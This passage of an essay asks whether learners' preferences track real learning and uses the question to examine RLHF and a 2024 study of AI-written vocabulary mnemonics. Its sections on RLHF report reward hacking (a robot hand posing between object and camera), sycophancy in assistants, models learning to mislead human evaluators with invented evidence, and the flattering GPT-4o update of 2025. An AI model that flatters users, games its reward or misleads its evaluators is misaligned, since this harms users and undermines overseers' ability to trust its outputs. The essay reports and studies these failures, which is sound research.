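| Passes: verbal learners | 60 | 70 |
| Fails: visual learners | 80 | 65 |
| Fails: verbal learners | 70 | 65 |

If everyone learns better with pictures, a teacher has no reason to find out anyone's learning style, even if visual learners gain more from pictures than verbal learners do. That result therefore doesn't support matching lessons to styles. Showing that visual learners enjoy pictures more, or do well with them, isn't enough either. Pashler and colleagues found very few studies with the right design to test whether matching helps, and some of those contradicted the claim that it does.

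Knoll and colleagues (2017) tested whether learning styles affect people's predictions of what they will remember. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their preference for words or pictures, then studied a list of word pairs and a list of picture pairs. The more verbal people considered themselves, the better they expected to remember the words, and likewise for visual people and pictures, but their styles were unrelated to what they recalled.

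If Knoll's participants are typical, a tutor who gave all learners their favourite format would make them more confident without helping them remember more. The tutor could easily mistake learners' predictions for useful information about what each learner needs, because the predictions are consistent and differ from person to person.

### What students know about good methods

Students judge study methods better when the question is about someone else. Rea, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Students Can (Mostly) Recognize Effective Learning*, had 517 undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin read about three imaginary students. One spreads out her studying, quizzes herself and maps how ideas relate. Another goes over the material for hours at a time and highlights passages. The third sets goals, plans her time and asks for help. When asked which one would do best on the exam, 79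 percent of the undergraduates picked the student who quizzes herself, and 84 percent thought she would remember the most a year later.

Yet when they rated how often they studied like each of the three students, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), the student who highlights had the highest average rating, 3.28, and the one who quizzes herself had the lowest, 2.59. The most common reasons for not studying like her were the time it takes (57 percent), the effort it takes (31 percent) and doubt that they could do it well (27 percent).

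The description of the self-quizzing student combines several methods and mentions that she tries to think deeply, which would make anyone sound like a good student. So we can't tell from the votes which of her methods the undergraduates recognised. In another of the group's studies, 300 students each imagined a student from the top, middle or bottom of the class. Of those who imagined a top student, 66 percent thought the student would self-test both before and after reviewing the material, compared with 20 percent of those who imagined a bottom student. The three groups expected their imagined students to interleave about equally often.

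Carpenter and Sanchez (2025), in *A closer look at students’ knowledge of effective learning strategies*, asked 185 students at Oregon State University to rate the effectiveness of each method separately, from 1 to 10. Of these students, 88 gave a 9 or 10 to retrieval practice, 67 to spacing, and only 13 to interleaving. Of the students who rated spacing that highly, 55 percent said the planning might put them off using it, and 54 percent said the time might.

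Carpenter and Sanchez go too far in concluding that these answers rule out lack of awareness as the reason students don't use good methods. More than half of the students did not rate retrieval practice that highly, and students used each method more often the more effective they thought it was. But lack of awareness does seem to be a poor explanation for some students. In a course that had taught its 95 students about these methods and used them in class, Rea and colleagues found that only about 5 percent doubted the methods would work for them, while 61 percent blamed a lack of time.

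The results may differ from those of the earlier experiments partly because videos and apps have since made self-testing better known. But the questions were also different. A student can know that self-testing works in general and still feel, after an evening of it, that they learned little. People also do not always want to use a method they know works. Students can use what they know to judge which method would earn the best exam score, but which one they would like to use tonight also depends on how tired they are and what else they have to do.

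### Which items do I know?

Learners judge best when they predict which of the items they studied they will remember, especially if they wait a little first. Nelson and Dunlosky discovered the effect of waiting in 1991. Hughes, Taylor and Thomas (2018), in *Study techniques differentially influence the delayed judgment-of-learning accuracy*, distinguish two ways in which these predictions, called judgments of learning, can be accurate. Absolute accuracy is how closely the predicted level of recall matches the actual level, and relative accuracy is how well the order of the predictions matches which items learners actually remember.

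Suppose a learner gives four words a 90, 70, 50 and 30 percent chance of recall, and later recalls the first and the third. The average prediction was 60 percent and the result was 50, so in absolute terms the learner was 10 points too confident. For relative accuracy, researchers look at every pair made up of one recalled and one forgotten word. Here there are four such pairs. In three of them the recalled word had the higher prediction, and in one the forgotten word did. The usual measure is a correlation called gamma:

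γ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs that are not ties)

For this learner, gamma is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. A gamma of 1 means that every recalled word had a higher prediction than every forgotten one, and guessing would produce 0 on average.

In 2011, Rhodes and Tauber combined the results of many such experiments. Hughes and colleagues report that the average gamma in that analysis was .42 when people judged immediately after studying an item and .77 when they judged after a delay. This means that people put about 71 percent of pairs in the right order when they judged immediately, and about 89 percent when they waited.

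A delay helps learners judge because it changes the cue they judge from. Right after reading "light–lamp", learners still have "lamp" in mind, including those who will forget it by tomorrow. Ten minutes later, a learner who sees only "light" has to search memory for the other word. The final test requires the same search, so the attempt gives a good indication of how the learner will do. Yan and colleagues add that people who wait also get a sense of how quickly they forget.

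To predict their recall well, learners have to try to remember the answer without seeing it. In an experiment that Yan and colleagues describe, people compared the effects of testing and restudying on word pairs. Their predictions for individual pairs improved only when they predicted after a delay and saw just the first word. Part of the improvement may come from the attempt itself. Recalling a word is practice, so a learner who recalls it and then predicts success is more likely to be right.

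Waiting before predicting a test result does not always make the prediction accurate. Hughes and colleagues had 85 children aged 11 and 12 study 16 word pairs, wait five minutes and then predict how well they would do on a multiple-choice test. The gamma correlation between predictions and results was only .16 for children who had read the pairs twice, and .06 for those who had thought of a linking word for each pair. Children who had tested themselves predicted more accurately than those who had only read. Multiple-choice results are harder to predict than recall, because a child who cannot recall a word may still recognise it in a list.

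Knowing which items they have learned helps learners decide what to study next. In experiments that Kornell and Metcalfe published in 2006, people learned more when they could choose which items to restudy. When they had to choose among items they did not yet know, they picked the easiest ones and benefited from doing so, presumably because those needed only a little more work. However, they chose only what to study, and the method was the same for every item.

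Someone choosing between two memory aids for "benevolent" has none of these advantages, because the answer is in view and there is no delay. A developer could hide the aids, wait a day and ask the person to try to recall the meaning before voting. This would show whether the person still knew the word, but because they had read both aids, they would have little way of telling which one had helped.

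## 2017 to 2025: language models trained on what people say they prefer

Developers first used people's choices to train large neural networks on tasks whose results could be judged at a glance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them a score to maximise. Every so often, a contractor watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one closer to the goal, which usually took three to five seconds. A reward model trained on these choices supplied the missing score.

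The method suited goals that people can recognise but not easily put into a formula. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 choices, which one person made in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for a good backflip, and the robot they trained on it jumped less elegantly.

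The announcement also describes a failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators lacked only information about depth, and the researchers solved the problem by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

### From backflips to an assistant for everything

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. The usual automatic score, ROUGE, counts overlaps with a summary that a person wrote, but for the best models' summaries it matched people's choices about as often as random guessing would. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected 64,832 human comparisons of summaries and used them to train a model. People preferred this model's summaries to human-written ones 61 percent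 of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

Collecting these votes cost less than the alternatives but still took thousands of hours of paid work. The researchers trained the labellers closely because labellers in an earlier project had liked summaries that its researchers thought poor. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a model heavily to score well on an early version of the reward model, its summaries improved at first and then got worse, until higher scores went with lower approval from people.

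A year later, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed using such comparisons for an assistant that could help with any task involving text. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defines a helpful assistant as one that always tries to do what is in people's "best interests". But the users who gave feedback were asked to pick the more helpful and honest of two answers, which recorded their stated preference and not whether the answer benefited them. Askell and colleagues expressly left open whether an assistant should follow people's preferences, their idealised preferences or their wellbeing.

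Training on people's preferences caught on because raters can be asked which response they prefer whether it is a poem, a recipe or a memory aid. Nobody has to agree beforehand on what counts as success or wait to see whether a response achieves it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that such training improved results on almost every test of ability, but also raises the concern that it might align models only "on the surface".

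### Inconsistent votes and agreeable answers

Which answer people say they prefer depends partly on how researchers ask. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate single answers from 1 to 7, and separately had people choose between two answers or call them equal. They checked whether the higher-rated answer was also the one people chose.

| Result for 500 pairs of answers | Share |
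|---|---|
| Ratings and choices agreed | 40.6% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The two formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report this as 60 percent disagreement, most of which comes from ties. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. Even within the choice format, one person's answer matched the majority of three others only about 63 percent of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie.

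The format in which people judged answers also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by choosing between answers, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the reward model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings.

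A more serious worry was sycophancy, in which a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. In one test they asked a question and then replied to the model's answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

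"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) examined whether people's votes contribute to models' tendency to agree with users. The study used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of votes from Anthropic's work on assistants. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and the study then used these features to predict the votes. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors, but truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. In a separate test, people usually preferred an answer that corrected a user's mistake, but sometimes chose a well-written one that confirmed it.

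But an answer that agrees with the user may simply be right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sorted votes by whether the user's claim was valid. The votes came from HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models; and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often voters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

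| Source of votes | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the votes that Sharma and colleagues had analysed, the preference for agreement is much stronger when the user is right about a fact than when the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter. On Chatbot Arena, the pattern is reversed. So voters do not favour flattery everywhere, and a developer can get a different result by changing who votes or what they vote on. A language model judged how agreeable each answer was, but using two other models as judges gave the same overall direction.

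### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which was which.

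| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's share of correct outputs hardly changed after training, but it backed its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote.

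These figures probably exaggerate what ordinary RLHF does. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model was given no passage, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded good.

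Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with Chatbot Arena votes and a newer language model, and gave both models the whole passage. This time, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passage again, it learned little, so the missing text mattered a great deal. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people.

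As with the robot hand, the remedy was to supply missing information. Nobody can do that when people vote on memory aids, because next week's recall hasn't happened yet. The faulty experiment may therefore be a better guide than the corrected one to training on those votes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

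OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says the click signal probably added to the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI does not say how much each contributed.

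Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version with a small number of users. Such trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between answers and patterns of use, and the results were good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. The trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of approval that the training had just increased.

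In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might well reduce flattery, because people can grow tired of it. It would do less for learners who never find out that another method would have worked better, such as the postal workers who were content with four hours of typing a day.

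OpenAI recognised the flattery within three days, partly from users' feedback. Users can see flattery in the answer itself. But if a memory aid fails after a week, they may blame the difficulty of the word or their own memory, and the thumbs-up they gave the aid stays in the data.

### How much learning comes with approval?

When developers select for approval, how much learners gain depends mainly on r, the correlation between approval and learning (in the earlier formula, r meant the reward score). Suppose a model writes 16 memory aids for one word and a developer keeps the one that people approve of most. If approval and learning are jointly normal, each follows a bell curve, and an aid with one standard deviation more approval produces, on average, r standard deviations more learning.

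The highest of 16 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen aid therefore averages about 1.77 standard deviations more approval than an average aid, and r × 1.77 standard deviations more learning. The last column of the table uses invented figures, assuming that 55 percent of students recall the word a week later with an average aid and that the standard deviation between aids is 10 percentage points.

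| r | Gain in approval | Gain in learning | Recall after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 73% |
| 0.4 | 1.77 | 0.71 | 62% |
| 0.06 | 1.77 | 0.11 | 56% |
| −0.2 | 1.77 | −0.35 | 51% |

A developer who measures only approval sees the same success in every row. Writing more aids does little to make up for a weak correlation between approval and learning. The most approved of 1,000 aids would be about 3.24 standard deviations above average in approval, but if the correlation were 0.06, it would produce only 0.19 standard deviations more learning than average.

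RLHF changes the model instead of picking from finished outputs, but the result depends on a similar quantity. Developers maximise the reward R minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is b times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. A larger b keeps the model closer to where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to this problem. The ideal trained model multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(R/b) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. When b is large, exp(R/b) is close to 1 + R/b, and average learning L changes by roughly

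change in average L ≈ Cov(R, L) / b

Cov(R, L) is the covariance of R and L, which is their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations. It is taken over the outputs that the starting model would write for one prompt.

The Franklin aid has a reward of 1.5 and 45 percent recall, and the benefit aid has a reward of 0.5 and 70 percent recall. If the starting model writes each half the time, average recall is 57.5 percent and the covariance is −6.25. With b = 10, the formula predicts a loss of about 0.63 percentage points, and the exact loss is 0.62. With b = 1, it predicts 6.25, and the exact loss is 5.8. With b = 0.1, it predicts an impossible loss of 62.5 points. The model would actually write the Franklin aid almost every time, and average recall would fall by 12.5 points to 45 percent.

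Shapira and colleagues apply this reasoning to sycophancy. Under weak training, a model agrees with false claims more often if agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than corrections. Even a small difference in reward can matter, although training has little to amplify if the starting model almost never agrees with them.

Both calculations make simplifying assumptions. The first assumes that the 16 aids are independent and that r is the same for the most approved aids as for the rest. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries show that such a relationship can break down at high scores. Shapira and colleagues also give an exact formula for picking the best of N outputs that does not assume bell curves. It weights each output by the share of outputs that score no higher, raised to the power N − 1. With 16 outputs, one at the 90th percentile has a weight of 0.21 and one at the median 0.00003,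 so the result depends mainly on whether the highest-scoring outputs help people learn. The second calculation assumes that the reward stays fixed, that training reaches the ideal solution and, for the simple formula, that b is large.

If a reward model is used to select outputs, r must be the correlation between its scores and learning. Reward models have since failed to predict which step-by-step plans help people. The correlation must also be calculated across different outputs for the same prompt, because some words are easy to remember with any aid. To estimate r for memory aids, researchers need both ratings and later recall for at least two aids per word.

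## 2024: a flashcard study compares students' ratings of mnemonics with their learning

In 2024 Balepur and colleagues compared students' ratings of two memory aids for the same word with how quickly students learned the word. They did not test recall a day or a week later, so the study does not quite provide the correlation that developers need.

The project grew out of Nishant Balepur's preparation for the GRE. Balepur, a doctoral student in computer science, found mnemonics "fun and effective" but struggled to invent some of them, according to Maryland Today's *UMD Team Creates AI Tool to Give Memory a Hand*. He and his colleagues built SMART, a language model that writes keyword mnemonics, and wanted to train it on students' feedback.

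The researchers further trained LLaMA-2 70B, a model from 2023, on 889 mnemonics that users of a website had submitted and voted for. The model then wrote five mnemonics for each of 1,000 GRE words. The researchers kept two for each word, favouring mnemonics that the model was likely to produce and that shared few words with each other, so that students would have a real choice.

### One card, step by step

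Suppose a student in the study reaches the card for "benevolent". She wrongly types "harmful", so the app shows her one of the two mnemonics, say the Franklin one. She rates it from 1 to 5, and the card goes back into the pile. When it comes up again, she types "kind". A program checks her answer against the correct definition, and she can overrule it. The app then removes the card, shows her both mnemonics and asks which would help her learn best, with the option to call them equal.

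The app also counts how many turns she needed to get the word right. Another student who gets "benevolent" wrong may see the benefit aid instead. If the students who studied with the benefit aid needed fewer turns on average, the researchers recorded an observed preference for it. They recorded one stated preference for the aid with the higher average rating and another for the aid with more votes.

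Each session covered 5 to 50 new words and went on until the student had answered every card correctly. Over three months, 47 students took part for $50 each. The researchers planted some obviously poor mnemonics among the choices and excluded two students who picked one. The other 45 supplied 1,693 choices, 389 ratings and 602 turn counts, not counting pairs of mnemonics with fewer than three answers. The study reports these as 2,684 "preferences", although a single rating or turn count shows a preference only when compared with the results for the other mnemonic.

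### How often the measures agreed

For each pair of mnemonics, the researchers checked whether two measures favoured the same one, excluding ties. The study does not report margins of error, so the intervals in the last column are calculated from its counts.

| Measures compared | Pairs | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and rating | 80 | 67.5% | 57 to 77% |
| Rating and learning | 73 | 50.7% | 39 to 62% |
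| Choice and learning | 59 | 40.7% | 29 to 53% |

Choices and ratings did better than the roughly 50 percent agreement expected by chance, so students' opinions were not random. But neither clearly matched the turn counts, and Balepur and colleagues conclude that "students cannot predict their learning".

In the last row, choices and learning agreed on 24 of 59 pairs. If the two were unrelated, a result at least this far from half would still turn up about one time in five. Most of Kornell and Bjork's students favoured the worse way of studying paintings, but these data don't show that students tend to choose the worse mnemonic. The interval probably understates the uncertainty, because it treats the pairs as independent even though the same 45 students judged many of them.

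The researchers also compared each student's rating of a mnemonic with the number of turns that student needed. If students could tell what helped them, high ratings would go with few turns and the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.06, close to zero. Taken at face value, this corresponds to the 0.06 in the earlier table, where selecting aids by approval barely improved recall.

That reading is uncertain because the correlation combines words of different difficulty and students who rate more or less generously. These differences could hide any ability students have to tell a good mnemonic from a bad one for the same word. The agreement table avoids this problem by comparing mnemonics only within a pair.

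### How much of the disagreement could be noise

The measure of learning was unreliable because the study had only about 3.5 turn counts for each pair, or fewer than two students per mnemonic. One student who was tired or already half knew the word could easily make the worse mnemonic look better.

To see how much this matters, consider an invented example in which every student needs either one turn or two. With the better aid, 60 percent of students need only one turn, and with the worse aid 50 percent do. If two students use each aid, the better aid has the lower average number of turns 39 percent of the time, the worse aid does 24 percent of the time, and the rest are ties. Excluding ties, the better aid has the lower average in 62 percent of cases.

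Now suppose that students' choices are right 75 percent of the time. The choices and the turn counts agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability

0.75 × 0.62 + 0.25 × 0.38 ≈ 0.56

So students who were right three times out of four would agree with the turn counts only slightly more often than a coin would. Statisticians call this weakening of a relationship by noisy measurement attenuation. The same calculation gives the following results for better and worse judges:

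| How often students choose the better aid | Expected agreement with turn counts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 62% |
| 75% | 56% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 44% |

Noise of this kind pulls agreement towards 50 percent but never past it, so it cannot by itself explain a figure of 41 percent. That figure must come from chance or from a real tendency to choose the worse aid. On these assumptions, the interval of 29 to 53 percent is evidence against the idea that students are right three times out of four. It is compatible with students doing slightly better than guessing, guessing, or usually being wrong. The interval for ratings is higher and would fit almost any row of the table.

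Balepur and colleagues checked how noisy their data were. Ratings of the same mnemonic had an average variance of 0.78, compared with 1.33 for random ratings. The variance for turn counts was 0.32, compared with 2.18 at random. But students usually needed only one or two turns, which left the counts little room to vary, so their low variance doesn't mean they reliably separated good mnemonics from bad ones.

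The researchers also report that the winning mnemonic in a pair took 1.24 turns on average and the losing one 2.13, which they describe as a clear gap in short-term effectiveness. But the winner appears to be whichever mnemonic took fewer turns, so some gap was guaranteed. In the invented example, if both mnemonics were equally good and half the students needed one turn with either, the winners would still average 1.2 turns and the losers 1.8. Much of the reported gap could therefore be luck. If the two mnemonics for a word often worked about equally well, even a perfect judge could not have predicted which would win.

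### When students gave their opinions

Students rated a mnemonic just after getting a word wrong, before they had tried to use it to recall the word. They chose between two mnemonics just after getting the word right. A student who had learned "benevolent" with the Franklin mnemonic would see it again beside one she had never used. She might prefer it because it was familiar or because she had just succeeded with it, without knowing whether the other would have worked faster. Students who already knew the word also had to choose, although they had needed neither mnemonic.

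The students who voted on a pair of mnemonics were not always the ones whose turns determined which mnemonic worked better. Comparing votes with learning therefore partly tests whether one student's opinion predicts another student's progress. This is a flaw for a psychologist studying self-knowledge, but it is close to what a developer needs to test, because developers use reward models trained on some people's votes to choose what other people will read.

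The study's main result concerns readers, so the age of the models matters less. LLaMA-2 is far behind the models of late 2026, and even after its final training SMART sometimes wrote useless mnemonics, such as one linking "peons" to "pions", a kind of subatomic particle. A current model would probably write better ones, but that wouldn't necessarily make it easier for readers to see which of two plausible mnemonics will work. Two good mnemonics may even be harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

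### What happens after the session

Balepur and colleagues accurately call the turn count a proxy for short-term learning, since it measures performance, not delayed recall. Balepur was less careful when speaking to Maryland Today, where he described observed preferences as "the actual learning outcomes".

The distinction is especially important for keyword mnemonics, because several experiments suggest that they speed up learning without improving retention. The closest parallel to the flashcard study is McDaniel, Pressley and Dunay's *Long-Term Retention of Vocabulary After Keyword and Context Learning* (1987), in which college students studied 30 English words until they could recall every meaning, much as Balepur's students did. The words were easier to learn with the keyword method than by studying them in a meaningful context, but a week later recall was the same for both methods. A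 mnemonic that helps a student learn a flashcard in fewer turns may likewise make no difference to recall a week later.

However, *Keyword Mnemonic And Retention Of 2Nd-Language Vocabulary Words* (Wang, Thomas and Ouellette, 1992) reports four experiments in which keyword learners forgot more over time than people who repeated the words by rote. In *Long-Term Retention Under Conditions Of Intentional Learning And The Keyword Mnemonic*, people learned 24 Tagalog nouns. Everyone did well on an immediate test, but two days later the keyword learners had forgotten almost twice as many words as the rote learners.

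In *Effect Of Keywords On Long-Term Retention*, keyword learners recalled more than people who had studied the words in context when tested immediately, but less when tested two days later. More practice was especially likely to help the keyword learners, which suggests that their lower recall after two days may come from stopping practice too early. Balepur's students stopped practicing a word after typing one correct answer.

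Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers at the University of Central Florida, and other studies have found lasting benefits. *Text-to-Image Generation for Vocabulary Learning Using the Keyword Method* (Attygalle, Kljun and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people given keywords still remembered more words after six weeks. *WordCraft* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites another that found retention after ten years, with brief reviews improving recall.

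Wang and colleagues argue that most studies favouring keywords were flawed because they tested the same people immediately and again later. An immediate test gives people retrieval practice on every word they get right. Keyword learners get more words right at first, so they get more of this practice, and the later test can make the keywords look more durable than they are. Wang and colleagues avoided this by testing some people immediately and others only after the delay.

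All of these experiments compared keywords with another method, whereas Balepur's students compared two keyword mnemonics. Faster forgetting might affect both equally, leaving the better one ahead, or it might affect one more than the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that people's existing associations with a keyword interfere when they later try to retrieve the new image. If so, students could forget "Ben Franklin", a name that may bring kites and banknotes to mind, faster than "benefit". This is speculation, but it shows how the mnemonic that helps more within a session could help less a week later.

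One student interviewed by Shao and colleagues had this kind of experience. To remember "skyscraper", she imagined a rapper bouncing on top of a building. She became absorbed in the scene but soon could not remember which word it was for. Another student sometimes made up a link that seemed fine at the time, then found that "it didn't really help me remember the word".

### Later studies of preference and recall

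No published study appears to repeat Balepur's comparison with a test days later. Some studies of computer-written mnemonics measured only opinions. Lee, McNichols and Lan (2024), in *Exploring Automated Keyword Mnemonics Generation with Large Language Models via Overgenerate-and-Rank*, had GPT-4 write mnemonics for 60 words and asked English teachers and learners how useful they seemed. The mnemonics received similar ratings to those from a published book, but nobody tested whether they improved recall.

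Other studies measured both opinions and memory, but only briefly or for different material. In *SmartPhone* (2023), people studied 36 German words for 30 seconds each, took recall tests and then rated how helpful the cues had been, all in about 40 minutes. *Generating Memorable Mnemonic Encodings of Numbers* (2017) had a more suitable schedule, in which participants said how easy different computer-written phrases for eight-digit numbers seemed and tried to recall them after five minutes and after a week. A similar experiment with two mnemonics per word would supply much of what the flashcard study lacks.

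Three recent studies did measure both learners' opinions and delayed recall. Attygalle and colleagues added images generated by DALL-E 2 to the keyword method. In *Supporting Orthographic Recall of Chinese Characters through Self-Generated Compositional Mnemonic Stories*, Kurz (2026) had learners write their own stories about the parts of Chinese characters. In *Progressive Sentences*, Janaka, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed people sentences in an invented language through smart glasses, with or without four-second pauses between words, and used no mnemonics.

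| Study | What learners favoured | Recall soon after study | Later recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attygalle and colleagues, 32 people | Added images (66% preferred them) | 87% with images, 82% without | 42.5% with images, 29.1% without, after a week |
| Kurz, 8 people | Own stories (rated 4.38 of 7 for ease, against 3.75 without) | 61% with stories, 42% without | 55% with stories, 38% without, after two days (7 people) |
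| Janaka and colleagues, 12 people | Pauses while walking (9 of 12 preferred them) | 4.7 words with pauses, 3.1 without | No significant difference after a week |

None of the three results shows learners clearly favouring the version that left them remembering less. These results are useful to weigh against the older experiments on study methods, though each of the three has weaknesses.

Attygalle's participants learned ten Japanese or Slovenian words with images and ten without. They spent about 20 minutes on the words with images and under 15 on the others, so the extra time may explain some of the benefit. They also took both the immediate and the delayed test, the design that Wang and colleagues criticised. When participants failed to recall a word in the immediate test, the researchers showed them its image or written description, which gave them another chance to study it. Attygalle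 and colleagues describe the difference after a week as statistically significant, but the reported F value, 0.282, is far too small for that, so at least one of the two must be wrong.

Participants' opinions were also less clear than the preference figure suggests, since only half thought they had done better with the images. Some of the others who preferred the images may simply have enjoyed them.

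In Kurz's pilot, the difference in recall could be due to chance, and writing a story made learners spend 1.69 times as long on each character. Learners rated the characters with stories as somewhat easier to learn, but their average agreement that the mnemonic felt natural was only 2.5 out of 5. One learner found the story unnecessary while writing it, but later remembered the character during the test by thinking of a man playing the flute energetically.

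Janaka's participants said the pauses gave them time to practise the words, and the pauses did raise immediate recall while people were walking. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a lasting benefit. Its results are also consistent with people being able to tell what helps their immediate recall but not what will help them remember later.

Shao and colleagues add evidence that learners don't always dislike effort. They divided 48 students into three groups, which learned eight English words with ordinary flashcards, a chat program based on GPT-4o, or WordCraft, a tool that leads students through making their own keyword, story and image. Students who used WordCraft gave it a higher rating for mental demand (5.12 out of 7) than the other groups gave flashcards (3.94) or the chat program (3.62). They were also the most willing to use their tool often, at 6.06,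 compared with 5.19 for flashcards and 3.50 for the chat program. They found the work less frustrating, and some called it productive. These results are evidence against the idea that people always take effort as a sign of failure, though each student tried only one tool.

In all four studies, learners judged a tool or a way of studying after using it for several words, whereas Balepur's students judged individual mnemonics. Attygalle's participants did something similar when they picked one of four images for each word. But they studied only the image they picked, so nobody knows whether a rejected image would have helped more.

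## 2024: combining ratings and learning into one training signal

Balepur and colleagues trained SMART on students' opinions as well as turn counts, even though the opinions were a poor guide to how fast students learned, because turn counts alone can favor a mnemonic that is objectionable for other reasons. For example, one of the model's own mnemonics linked "obtuse" to "abuse", on the grounds that someone you abuse may not understand the situation, just as an obtuse person is slow to understand. An annotator objected that this might hurt people who had suffered abuse. The mnemonic got a rating of 1 out of 5 and no votes, but the student who studied with it learned the word in one turn, the best possible turn count.

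One student's success is little evidence that the mnemonic works, but the worry behind the example is reasonable. The researchers cite earlier findings that bizarre images can help memory, and rewarding a model only for how quickly people learn would not discourage cruel ones. They compare this to news services that optimise for clicks and end up spreading misinformation. Training only on learners' opinions has the opposite weakness, because it would miss mnemonics that work but that learners don't like. The researchers therefore treated being liked and helping people learn as equally valuable goals and looked for a way to combine them.

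### One hidden number for each mnemonic

They used a Bayesian model to estimate each mnemonic's effectiveness, θ, which lies between 0 and 1 and can't be observed directly. The model starts with every value of θ equally likely, then gives more weight to the values that make the students' votes, ratings and turn counts most probable.

For each kind of data, the model multiplies θ by its own slope for that kind, adds a constant that is also specific to that kind, and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The Bradley-Terry formula uses the same function. The model estimates the slopes and constants from the data along with θ.

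For choices, this gives mnemonic A a weight pA and mnemonic B a weight pB, and ties get a weight τ of their own:

P(A chosen) = pA / (pA + pB + τ)

P(tie) = τ / (pA + pB + τ)

If A has a weight of 0.6, B has a weight of 0.3 and τ is 0.3, students would choose A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and call the two equal the remaining quarter.

Ratings follow a multinomial distribution, which gives the probability of any set of counts across several categories, here the five possible ratings. The researchers entered the ratings as running totals (how many were 1 or lower, 2 or lower, and so on), so a rating of 1 adds to all five totals and a rating of 5 only to the last.

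Turn counts follow a geometric distribution, which describes how many tries it takes to succeed when every try has the same chance p:

P(success on turn t) = (1 − p)^(t−1) × p

The average number of turns is 1/p. This is a simplification, because a student who has seen a card and its mnemonic twice should do better on the third try than on the first.

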